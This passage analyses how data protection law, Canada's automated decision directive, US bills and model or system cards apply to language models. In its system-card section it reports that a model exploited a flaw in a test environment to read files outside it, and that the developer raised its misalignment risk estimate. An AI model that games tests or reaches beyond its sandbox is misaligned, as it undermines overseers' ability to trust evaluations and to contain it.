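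The GDPR still applies to the false answer, because a statement about an identifiable person is personal data whether or not it is true. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained about ChatGPT to the Austrian data protection authority. According to Ruschemeier, noyb alleged that ChatGPT had given incorrect information about Schrems, and that OpenAI had neither corrected it nor answered a request for the data it processed. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, after ChatGPT falsely said that a man had murdered two of his children.

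Developers have partial remedies. They can block answers that contain a particular name, but that also suppresses true statements and affects everyone who shares the name. A chatbot that looks the person up on the web can give a better answer if the page it finds is right. Developers can also warn users that answers may contain mistakes, but a warning doesn't remove the accusation.

Article 5(1)(d) judges accuracy by the purpose of the processing, which also gives developers a legal argument for leniency. A developer could say that its model is meant to produce plausible text, not to serve as a register of facts. This argument is weak for a product that people commonly use to look things up, but it shows how the lack of a defined purpose can undermine the accuracy duty as well as purpose limitation.

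The accuracy principle still works for databases and documents that a chatbot consults, because somebody can correct them. It also formally applies to statements that the model generates by itself, but it is largely ineffective there because nobody can make the required corrections in a way that reliably protects the person concerned.

Some governments would prefer to weaken the duty. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), Germany proposed severe limits on people's rights to get information from AI companies and to have errors corrected. Those rights already fail in practice, and the proposal would have turned that failure into a legal exemption. KIberblick reports no such limit in the position that EU governments agreed in October 2026.

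### Who answers for the data

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, while a processor only handles data on the controller's behalf. An employer that hires a payroll firm, for example, is the controller because it decides whom to pay and why, and the firm is its processor. Organisations that make such decisions together are joint controllers.

The developer of a language model chooses the means of processing, and the deployer chooses the purpose. If a recruiter gives the model eighty CVs, the recruiter's employer is therefore a controller for those CVs, although it had no say in the training. The developer might act as the employer's processor under a business contract. If the developer also trains its next model on the recruiter's conversations, it becomes a controller for that use because it is pursuing its own purpose.

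The EDPB assigns responsibility by dividing the processing into stages. It says organisations should settle their roles before processing starts, and that different stages may have successive or joint controllers. This replaces the assumption of a single deployer with the assumption that someone is responsible for each stage. The approach works reasonably well between companies with lawyers and contracts. It is harder to apply to private users, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. If someone asks a chatbot about a neighbour out of curiosity, only the company that runs the chatbot could have the controller's duties.

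The deployer's duty to check the model is also hard to carry out. The EDPB suggests looking at where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement, and checking more closely when the use is riskier. An employer deploying a model will usually know little about where the data came from, so it depends heavily on authorities to find infringements.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

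On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In April it suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take several measures, including a public information campaign.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), announced that December, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training. It also objected to the company's privacy information, its lack of age checks, and its failure to report the breach to the Garante or carry out the campaign as ordered. The violations did not include purpose limitation or accuracy, so even an upheld fine would have left those duties largely untested.

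On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision because the wrong authority had taken it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one country deals mainly with that country's authority in cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

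The Garante had sent the Irish regulator the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered complete before that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority as long as no authority has made a final decision. The court therefore did not need to examine OpenAI's other objections, including those about training, accountability and transparency.

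The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the wider record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". An employer that follows the EDPB's advice and looks for a finding against OpenAI will no longer find a valid one in this case. The ruling also shows a weakness outside the duties themselves, because three years after the breach the enforcement system had not settled which country should judge it.

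### The Digital Omnibus: a legal basis for AI

The Digital Omnibus, whose changes to automated decisions were largely dropped in the Council, would also add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The Commission's proposed Article 88c recognises developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests and give people an unconditional right to object. Another provision would allow AI systems to retain some sensitive data that developers cannot feasibly remove.

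The governments initially resisted. In comments published in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia warned that special clauses for AI would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. By April 2026 the Council had rejected Article 88c in its draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, although the EU's data protection bodies had supported it provided there were safeguards. Denmark complained in June that the changes left little real simplification for AI. The Irish presidency then revived the clause as Article 88bis, and the governments included it in their October position.

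KIberblick reports that the Council's version lets companies rely on legitimate interest instead of consent to develop and operate AI, and keeps the balancing test. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply whatever the legal basis. That right seems weaker than the Commission's unconditional one, because Article 21 normally requires people to give reasons related to their own situation and lets a controller continue processing their data if it has compelling grounds. Sensitive data would be allowed only if its presence was incidental. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

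The Council also proposes that pseudonymised data (data with names or other identifiers replaced) should not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. A developer that bought such data for training could then be free of GDPR duties when handling them.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's clause a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, including those of people who were never customers and those who wrote their posts decades ago. It adds that the promised safeguards are empty because Articles 21 and 24 apply already. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* makes a related point about the Commission's version: objecting is largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data, since nobody has an obvious way to remove one person's contribution.

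Supporters answer that developers already rely on legitimate interest and need to know whether the law allows it. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the clause as a gain because it confirms that consent is not the only basis for large-scale training, but warns that parts of the Omnibus could create new uncertainty. Irish ministers have defended the Council's whole package as a way to cut costs while maintaining existing policy goals.

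noyb overstates the change if the balancing test survives as KIberblick describes, because processing would not become lawful automatically. Its criticism of the safeguards is stronger. A clause that names AI as a legitimate interest may also influence how authorities strike the balance, even if the test stays the same on paper. Nor does a legal basis settle purpose limitation by itself. The social network would still have to show that training is compatible with the reason it collected the knee patient's post, unless courts read the new clause as answering that question too.

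If Parliament and the Council agree on the clause, the law will have been amended to provide a legal basis for training, which has so far relied on a stretched reading of the existing rules. That agreement is some way off. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in October.

### Tying a model to a purpose

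Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier propose a more demanding fix, which is to apply purpose limitation to the trained model as well as to the data. Whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose, and nobody could use it for anything else, even if it contained no personal data. They are concerned about secondary use, such as an insurer or employer assessing people with a model built for medical research.

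The proposal would close the gap in the EDPB's approach, under which an anonymous model falls outside the GDPR no matter how its developer obtained the data. It would also protect people who were never in the training set but whom the model may later be used to judge. It looks practical for a narrow medical model, since the developer knows the purpose and can put it in the licence.

Purpose limitation is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. If the developer may declare "general assistance" as the purpose, the rule excludes almost no uses, but requiring it to name one task would prevent it from selling a general-purpose model. A workable compromise might be to prohibit certain uses unless someone has tested the model for them. This would still be hard to enforce once a developer publishes the weights, as Mistral did with Mixtral 8x7B, because anyone who downloads the model can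 use it without the developer's knowledge. The duty would then have to fall on the deployer, who knows the purpose but usually cannot inspect the training.

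## Canada's algorithmic impact assessment and the American bills like it

GDPR Article 22 does little for the disability claimant whose medical letter is left out of a summary, because an official still makes the final decision. In 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, issued a rule that applies whether a person or a system makes the final decision. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Before using such a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system's likely effects, and publish the result.

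The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, in about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is outside it because of its own statute. This is a large gap, since *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide by the digital services firm Button, describes the agency as one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. The directive is also an internal policy, not an act of Parliament. Departments answer to the Treasury Board for following it, and an applicant generally can't go to court just because a department skipped the questionnaire.

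### The questionnaire and its score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to manage the risk. Each answer carries points. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers add up to at most 77.

Suppose a department wants a language model to summarise benefit applications for the officers who decide them. The maximum scores below are real, but the summariser's points are invented because the actual points would depend on the department's answers.

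| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 24 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

A raw score of 90 is 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts the summariser in Level III of four. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The threshold here is 61.6 points, so with 61 points there is no deduction and the summariser stays in Level III. With 62 points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent of the maximum, and the summariser moves to Level II.

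The level determines what the department has to do. The table gives some of the requirements in the directive's April 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Likely impact | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing, possibly hard to reverse | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
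| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | Documentation and recurring courses | Treasury Board |

A human must make the final decision for systems at Level III and above. Outside experts must review any system above Level I, and the department must publish at least a summary of their findings. The Secretariat has since amended the directive, and Button describes a stricter rule under which deputy ministers also approve Level II systems.

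So one mitigation point could spare the department the training courses and, under the 2023 text, its deputy head's approval. Any scheme with thresholds has this problem. A more serious problem for language models is the instruction to pick the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know the answer to a question. A department that rents a language model often can't find out what is in the training data, as it could if it had built its own scoring system, and it scores lower for not knowing. If the summariser lost six of its 90 points this way, it would drop to just under 50 per cent and reach Level II with no mitigation. The tool's designers probably wanted to keep unfinished projects from getting inflated scores, but the instruction works only if someone in the department can eventually learn the answer.

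Real systems can score low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that manages the workload of benefit claims gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, based on an earlier version of the assessment tool. Those scores placed the system at Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice to the people whose claims it sorts.

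### How a 2019 definition reaches a chatbot

The directive's definition predates ChatGPT but covers language models without any rewriting. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it makes or supports an administrative decision "at any point in the decision-making process". An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The guide's examples include a tool that summarizes client information for officers to use in determining eligibility, a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, and a tool that filters résumés.

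The Canadian rule therefore covers the claimant with the missing letter. It is enough that an officer saw the summary while deciding her case, whereas under the reasoning in SCHUFA she would have to show that the summary settled it. The directive would also cover the recruiter who ranked eighty applicants with a chatbot if she were hiring for a federal department.

The definition could cover even a calculator, so the guide excludes systems that only do arithmetic or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. It also excludes actions that don't affect anyone's rights, "such as research, program evaluation, brainstorming and drafting documents". For example, an officer may use a chatbot to summarise an unclassified news article for colleagues without an impact assessment.

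Drafting and deciding are harder to separate when a language model does the drafting. Suppose an officer is inclined to refuse a claim and asks a chatbot to write the letter. If she has already worked out her reasons, the chatbot only saves her some typing. Otherwise it supplies the reasons, and the claimant will have to argue against them. The exclusion depends on the effect on people's rights, so a careful lawyer would put a letter with chatbot-supplied reasons in scope. An officer in a hurry may well see "drafting documents" on the list of exempt tasks and assume that hers is exempt.

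A bigger gap is that the directive assumes each system comes from a planned project. The assistant deputy minister whose program uses the system is responsible for assessing it at the start of the design phase and again before it goes into production. When an officer pastes a file into a general assistant, there is no design phase, and the assistant deputy minister may never hear of it. The directive formally covers this use, but no one is in a position to notice that an assessment is due.

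Official advice may add to such uses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommends that departments without the capacity for their own AI projects train their staff and meanwhile experiment with free and low-cost tools, including online generative AI tools. It also advises a risk-based approach. The directive doesn't cover experiments as long as their results don't contribute to decisions about real clients, but it does cover a pilot that affects even a few clients. An officer can go from experimenting with a chatbot to using it on a real case just by pasting in a different document, whereas someone has to connect purpose-built software to live cases, which is a natural moment for an assessment.

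### The guide for everything else

For uses the directive leaves out, the government relies mainly on its Guide on the Use of Generative AI. The guide was first published in autumn 2023 and revised in winter 2024, and another update was under way in October 2025 (Macdonald 2025, *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service*). Its six principles, abbreviated as FASTER, are that public servants' use should be fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. The government has since added a policy notice on Microsoft's Copilot and direction on AI agents, both listed next to the directive in the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*.

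The guide covers the use of AI assistants in a browser, which the directive in practice misses, and it appeared within a year of ChatGPT, which is quick for a government. But it offers advice rather than imposing duties as the directive does, and it requires no score or form for the public to read. A public servant who uses the same assistant for a briefing note and then for a benefit file moves from work covered by the guide to work covered by the directive, and only she can tell that she has.

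### When the supplier changes the model

A department must update its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Under the scope guide, for example, a department needs a new assessment if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies the system to different people or uses it for another service. It doesn't need one for routine maintenance, security patches, or retraining that has no significant effect on those capabilities.

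These examples suit software that changes only when its owner decides to change it. If the supplier of the benefit summariser replaces the model with a more capable one, that looks like an upgrade, and the department should reassess. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The supplier might adjust the model to write shorter answers, and the new summaries might omit consultants' letters more often. The department can't tell whether this is a significant change until it has compared the old and new summaries, and it may not know that the model was changed.

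The department could handle this by running the same few hundred old files through the system every month and checking what the summaries leave out. It could also require the supplier, by contract, to keep one version of the model running and announce any replacement. The directive doesn't spell out either step, but it requires regular monitoring of outcomes, which a department could reasonably read as including the monthly test.

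Most departments probably can't meet another duty. Under the 2023 text, a department that uses proprietary software must ensure that the vendor delivers every released version for safekeeping, and the government keeps the right to test those versions in an audit or a court case. The copies are useful if a claimant challenges a decision two years later and someone has to rerun the program. But the companies that sell access to the leading language models run them on their own servers and don't hand over copies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to widen the duty to all software components, proprietary or not, but that would not have helped departments obtain copies of hosted models.

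### Two reviews

The government planned from the start to revise the directive often. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) called for a review every six months. By 2023, as language models were arriving in offices, the interval had grown to two years.

The third review ran from 2022 to 2023. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, discussed problems with explanations, peer review, the governance of data and models, and the timing of published assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* recommended testing models as well as data for bias, asking departments why they want to automate, and requiring them to release assessments before a system goes live. The government adopted these changes in April 2023. ChatGPT came out during the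 review, but the summary of the review's results in the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) doesn't mention generative AI. This omission matters less because the directive's definition already covered generative AI.

The fourth review dealt more directly with whether departments comply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that an assistant deputy minister sign a statement of compliance for each system before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. It dropped both ideas after consulting 50 institutions, more than half of them federal. *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025) gives two reasons: Canada's Chief Information Officer has no power to monitor compliance, which is the job of each department's head, and some of those consulted thought a published summary wouldn't improve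 compliance. People also asked for an independent regulator, but the Secretariat put that off to a later, broader update of its policies.

The amendments appeared in June 2025. According to Button, departments had until 24 June 2026 to make their existing systems comply. The questionnaire had also grown from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation. One proposed question would cover who developed the system and which model it uses. This is a useful question that a department renting its model can answer.

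The Secretariat's list of matters for later includes whether to extend the directive beyond automated decision systems to a wider range of tools, and whether the scoring works. Both bear directly on language models, and officials have left both weaknesses in place for now.

### Do departments comply?

Early compliance was poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment by then, and that it came from the Treasury Board itself. The article also quoted the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey, who said that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. Departments fill in the form themselves, so the second criticism matters more, especially when a score is near a threshold.

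Few more assessments followed. In spring 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 automated tools in use or on trial in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than two dozen assessments. The gap exaggerates the problem, because many of those tools don't decide anything about a person or are older than the directive. Fisheries officials, for example, don't need an assessment to use AI to spot whales in satellite images. But an outsider can't tell how many of the remaining tools should have had one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* reports that participants complained of this. The compliance statements that the Secretariat later rejected would have helped.

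The published forms also make it hard to count the assessments that concern generative AI, because counting the ticked "content generation" boxes would give the wrong number. The department ticked that box for the benefit workload system, which sorts claims. The form describes the capability as analysing large data sets to categorise, triage and serve content. The government now keeps a public AI Register, which, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, lists where and how federal institutions use or test AI. The register may show which systems lack an assessment, though an officer's private use of a chatbot is unlikely to appear there either.

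Outside reviewers have mostly asked the government to require more. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, described how the questions and scoring had changed and reported that the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an advocacy group's submission, asked for continuous monitoring and for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It cited nuclear power and aviation as models. That seems excessive for a tool that summarises benefit files, but continuous monitoring would deal with the supplier's unannounced updates better than a questionnaire that a department fills in twice before launch.

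The Canadian directive still works for language models that a department adopts as a project, although its scoring and its duty to keep copies work poorly for rented models. Officers who use general assistants on their own initiative largely bypass it.

### New York's task force

New York City tried to regulate its agencies' algorithms around the same time but stalled over how to define them. In 2017 council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of systems that target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and let the public test them. City officials and software vendors objected, and the council replaced the proposal with a task force. Local Law 49 of 2018 required the task force to recommend which systems should be subject to new procedures, how people could ask for an explanation, and how the city could detect and correct bias.

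The law defined an automated decision system as a computerised algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions", which is about as broad as the Canadian wording. City officials worried that it would cover spreadsheets and other office software. Task force members from outside the government wanted to keep the definition broad so that it would cover simple but harmful tools. They also wanted to work from examples, and some of them told the council in 2019 that the city hadn't given them a list of the systems its agencies used. The task force published its report in November 2019 without agreeing on which systems the rules should cover. Mayor Bill de Blasio then created the post of algorithms officer to continue the work.

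Language models didn't cause this failure, since city agencies weren't yet using them in this way. Canada avoided it with much the same definition by covering only systems used in administrative decisions and basing each system's duties on its score. The rule therefore covers a spreadsheet that ranks claimants by suspicion of fraud, but not one that only adds up payments. The New York members had to agree on which systems to cover before they knew what duties would follow, so each side had reason to fear the worst. The officials' worry would be better founded today, because word processors and email programs come with a language model that could assist in almost any decision.

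### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in the US Congress in April 2019. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to make companies assess their "high-risk" automated decision systems. The bill covered companies with annual receipts above $50 million or data on more than a million people, as well as data brokers. A system could be high-risk because it threatened privacy, might produce biased decisions, evaluated people extensively, used sensitive data such as race or health on a large scale, or monitored a large public place.

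This trigger required a company to judge the risk of a system as a whole rather than each of its uses. That is manageable for a credit score, but a general chatbot is high-risk when it ranks applicants and harmless when it plans a holiday, and its developer would have had to give one answer for both. The company could also keep the finished assessment secret, so few people would have found out if it had judged the risk badly.

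The sponsors changed what would trigger an assessment when they reintroduced the bill in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. The new version would have required a company to assess any process that used a computed result as a basis for a "critical decision", meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things such as jobs, housing, credit, education or health care. The company would also have had to send the FTC a summary, and the FTC would have published some of the information. The sponsors kept this approach in later versions, and recent state laws on consequential decisions use a similar one.

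The 2022 trigger works much better for the recruiter's employer, if the company is large enough to be covered. Hiring is on the list, and the chatbot's ranking served as a basis for choosing four people. The trigger applies even though she picked them herself and the software has many other uses. It has the same weakness as Canada's rule, because the employer can assess only a process it knows about.

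The bill also covered companies that supply a system they build for critical decisions, or reasonably expect a large company to use in them. The developer of a general chatbot could therefore have escaped the duty only if it didn't expect employers to use the chatbot in hiring. Few developers could honestly say that now, because recruiters talk openly about using chatbots. Congress has never passed any version of the bill, so no court or regulator has had to decide which uses a developer should expect.

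## Model cards: documentation written around an intended use

A department or company that has to assess a rented language model depends on what the developer discloses. Developers usually disclose this information in a model card, a document published with a trained model to explain what the model is for, how well it works and where it fails. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format because buyers had no way to learn about a model's systematic errors before using it. For example, commercial face recognition was already on sale when the researcher Joy Buolamwini found that it failed to detect her face.

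*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion document for data. Electronics makers supply each component with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet would record why and how its creators collected the data, what the data contain and what they are suitable for.

Both proposals were voluntary. Developers adopted model cards as a professional norm, and the EU and California later required similar documents for some models.

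### Nine parts and two examples

A model card was supposed to take up one or two pages and have nine parts. Mitchell and colleagues filled one in for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Part | What it asks for | The smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network for images |
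| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting; the test covers only age and gender |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and any cut-off | Four error rates at a cut-off of 0.5 |
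| Evaluation data | Which data the test used, and why | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same detail, where possible | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and harms | The faces belong to public figures |
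| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No results by race or skin type |

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted model cards to report results by group, including combinations of groups. They illustrated why with a failed lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others brought against General Motors in 1976. The judges saw that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Separate averages for women and for Black people can similarly hide a model's errors on Black women.

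When the smile detector labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men in general. Someone building an app that picks out happy moments might accept these errors, but someone who needs to know that a person is not smiling should probably look for another model.

The second example was the toxicity scorer in Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The card recommends using the scorer to help human moderators and advises against fully automated moderation. The testers put words such as "gay" into template sentences, some toxic and some harmless, and measured how well the scores separated the two kinds. Version 1 did badly on sentences with "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues used this to argue that each new version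 needs an updated card.

### Which parts a developer can still fill in

The toxicity scorer's model card shows that the format can work for a text model if the model has only one task. For a general-purpose model, the first difficulty is stating the intended use.

Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they like, so "general assistance" would be a truthful entry. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's newest language models as designed for "the most daunting technical challenges", which rules out very little. A vague intended use makes the rest of the card vague too, because developers are supposed to choose the groups, metrics and test data to suit it.

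Out-of-scope uses are easier to list, but the kind of entry has changed. One example from 2018, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), warned users where a model works badly. Developers of language models now mostly publish usage policies, which prohibit certain uses. A recruiter can learn from such a policy whether she may use a chatbot to rank applicants, but not whether it ranks them well, which she also needs to know.

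The relevant groups depend on who the output affects. For the smile detector, that is the person in the photograph. For a chatbot, it may be the user, an applicant whose CV the user pastes in, or a patient whose symptoms a relative describes. A developer can test the chatbot for common stereotypes, compare its performance across languages, and report the results. But the developer can't report how often the chatbot would shortlist women for one employer's vacancies, because that depends on the employer's prompt and applicants.

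Metrics have a similar limit. Developers can use a program to count errors in mathematics or code, but not in a summary of a CV. People or other models can grade summaries, but the score then depends partly on the graders. Even an accurate published benchmark score can be little help to a deployer with a different task.

CelebA came in separate training and test portions, so the smile detector was not trained on the photographs used to test it. But when a language model is trained on much of the public web, its training data may include the questions and answers from a published test. Even if a developer names its tests truthfully, a reader can't interpret the scores without knowing how far the tests overlap with the training data.

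A developer of a general-purpose model can still describe its training data if it chooses. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, contrasts a developer that withheld how it built its dataset with the makers of BLOOMZ, a large language model, who published a concise model card and a detailed list of data sources. Mitchell and colleagues had already allowed developers to withhold proprietary data and give only basic information about the groups represented. The scorer's card used this exception in part.

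General-purpose models make the intended-use section of a model card unworkable and weaken the sections that depend on it. Gaps in the training-data section, however, are mostly the developer's choice.

### From two pages to two hundred

Developers responded by writing much longer documents, which many of them call system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had six pages of assessment, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had over 200, according to Workroom Productions (2026), a software tester's blog. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine laboratories, lists OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words.

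Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is a good example. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, and Mythos, which blocks fewer requests in biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted users. The table of contents lists sections up to page 210. About 49 pages cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), 40 cover capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and 31 cover the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Another 27 cover the model's own welfare, which a model card for a smile detector would not have needed to address.

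Much of this information is useful, and some of it is unflattering. Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models did, and that it exploited a flaw in a test environment to read files outside it. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a company that builds a product on the model without them may get worse behaviour.

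The 2018 form had a section on intended uses, whereas the card's introduction refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy for prohibited uses and the requirements for high-risk ones. The card describes the training data in less than a page, much of it about the company's web crawler. It calls the data a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in this part of the next card, from November. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also lists those models' size and architecture as undisclosed, although the 2018 form included basic architecture.

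The September card includes a standard test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions, as well as results in several languages. But no heading in its table of contents concerns hiring. The recruiter's employer could read all 210 pages and still have to find out for itself whether the model ranks men and women differently.

Most documents called "system cards" also cover less than the name suggests. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* explains that NTIA uses the term for disclosures about an entire system, not just a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most published system cards concentrate on the model and leave out things like access controls, logging and limits on use. It also finds that companies use different sections in their cards and classify risks differently, which makes the cards very hard for a buyer to compare.

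The gap is wider for agents. Cambridge University's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents in a research index had their own system cards. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said many developers document the language model but disclose little about the agent they build on it. An agent's tools, memory and permissions affect what it does, so even a careful model card can omit the agent's most important behaviour.

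### How complete the cards are

Model cards often contained little detail even before ChatGPT. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111, or about 43 per cent, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads, so most models without cards had few users.

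The researchers used keywords to detect which sections developers had filled in. They found a training section in 74.3 per cent of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4 per cent and an evaluation section in 15.4 per cent. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39 per cent had a limitations section and 47 per cent an evaluation section. Only 8.1 per cent of the sections describing uses discussed misuse or unsuitable uses. Keyword detection can miss unusual wording and doesn't measure accuracy, but missed wording can't explain so large a gap between training and limitations. Many developers who had declared a task for their model therefore skipped the sections meant to protect people, and the arrival of general-purpose models doesn't explain that omission.

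Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards increase downloads. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately. This gives developers a reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that users chose or used models more wisely.

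*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reported better results from a later, much smaller sample. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it checked, over 90 per cent included evaluation metrics and roughly 60 per cent included out-of-scope uses. The two studies chose and read their cards differently, so the figures don't establish a trend. A filled-in section may also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users obtained.

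The best measure of disclosure by large developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives companies one point for each of 100 items they disclose about their main model. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time.

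| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The drop in 2025 partly reflects a harder test. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and the researchers tightened several others. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The rise in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because companies could for the first time submit information they had not published before. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, and in 2025 it did not.

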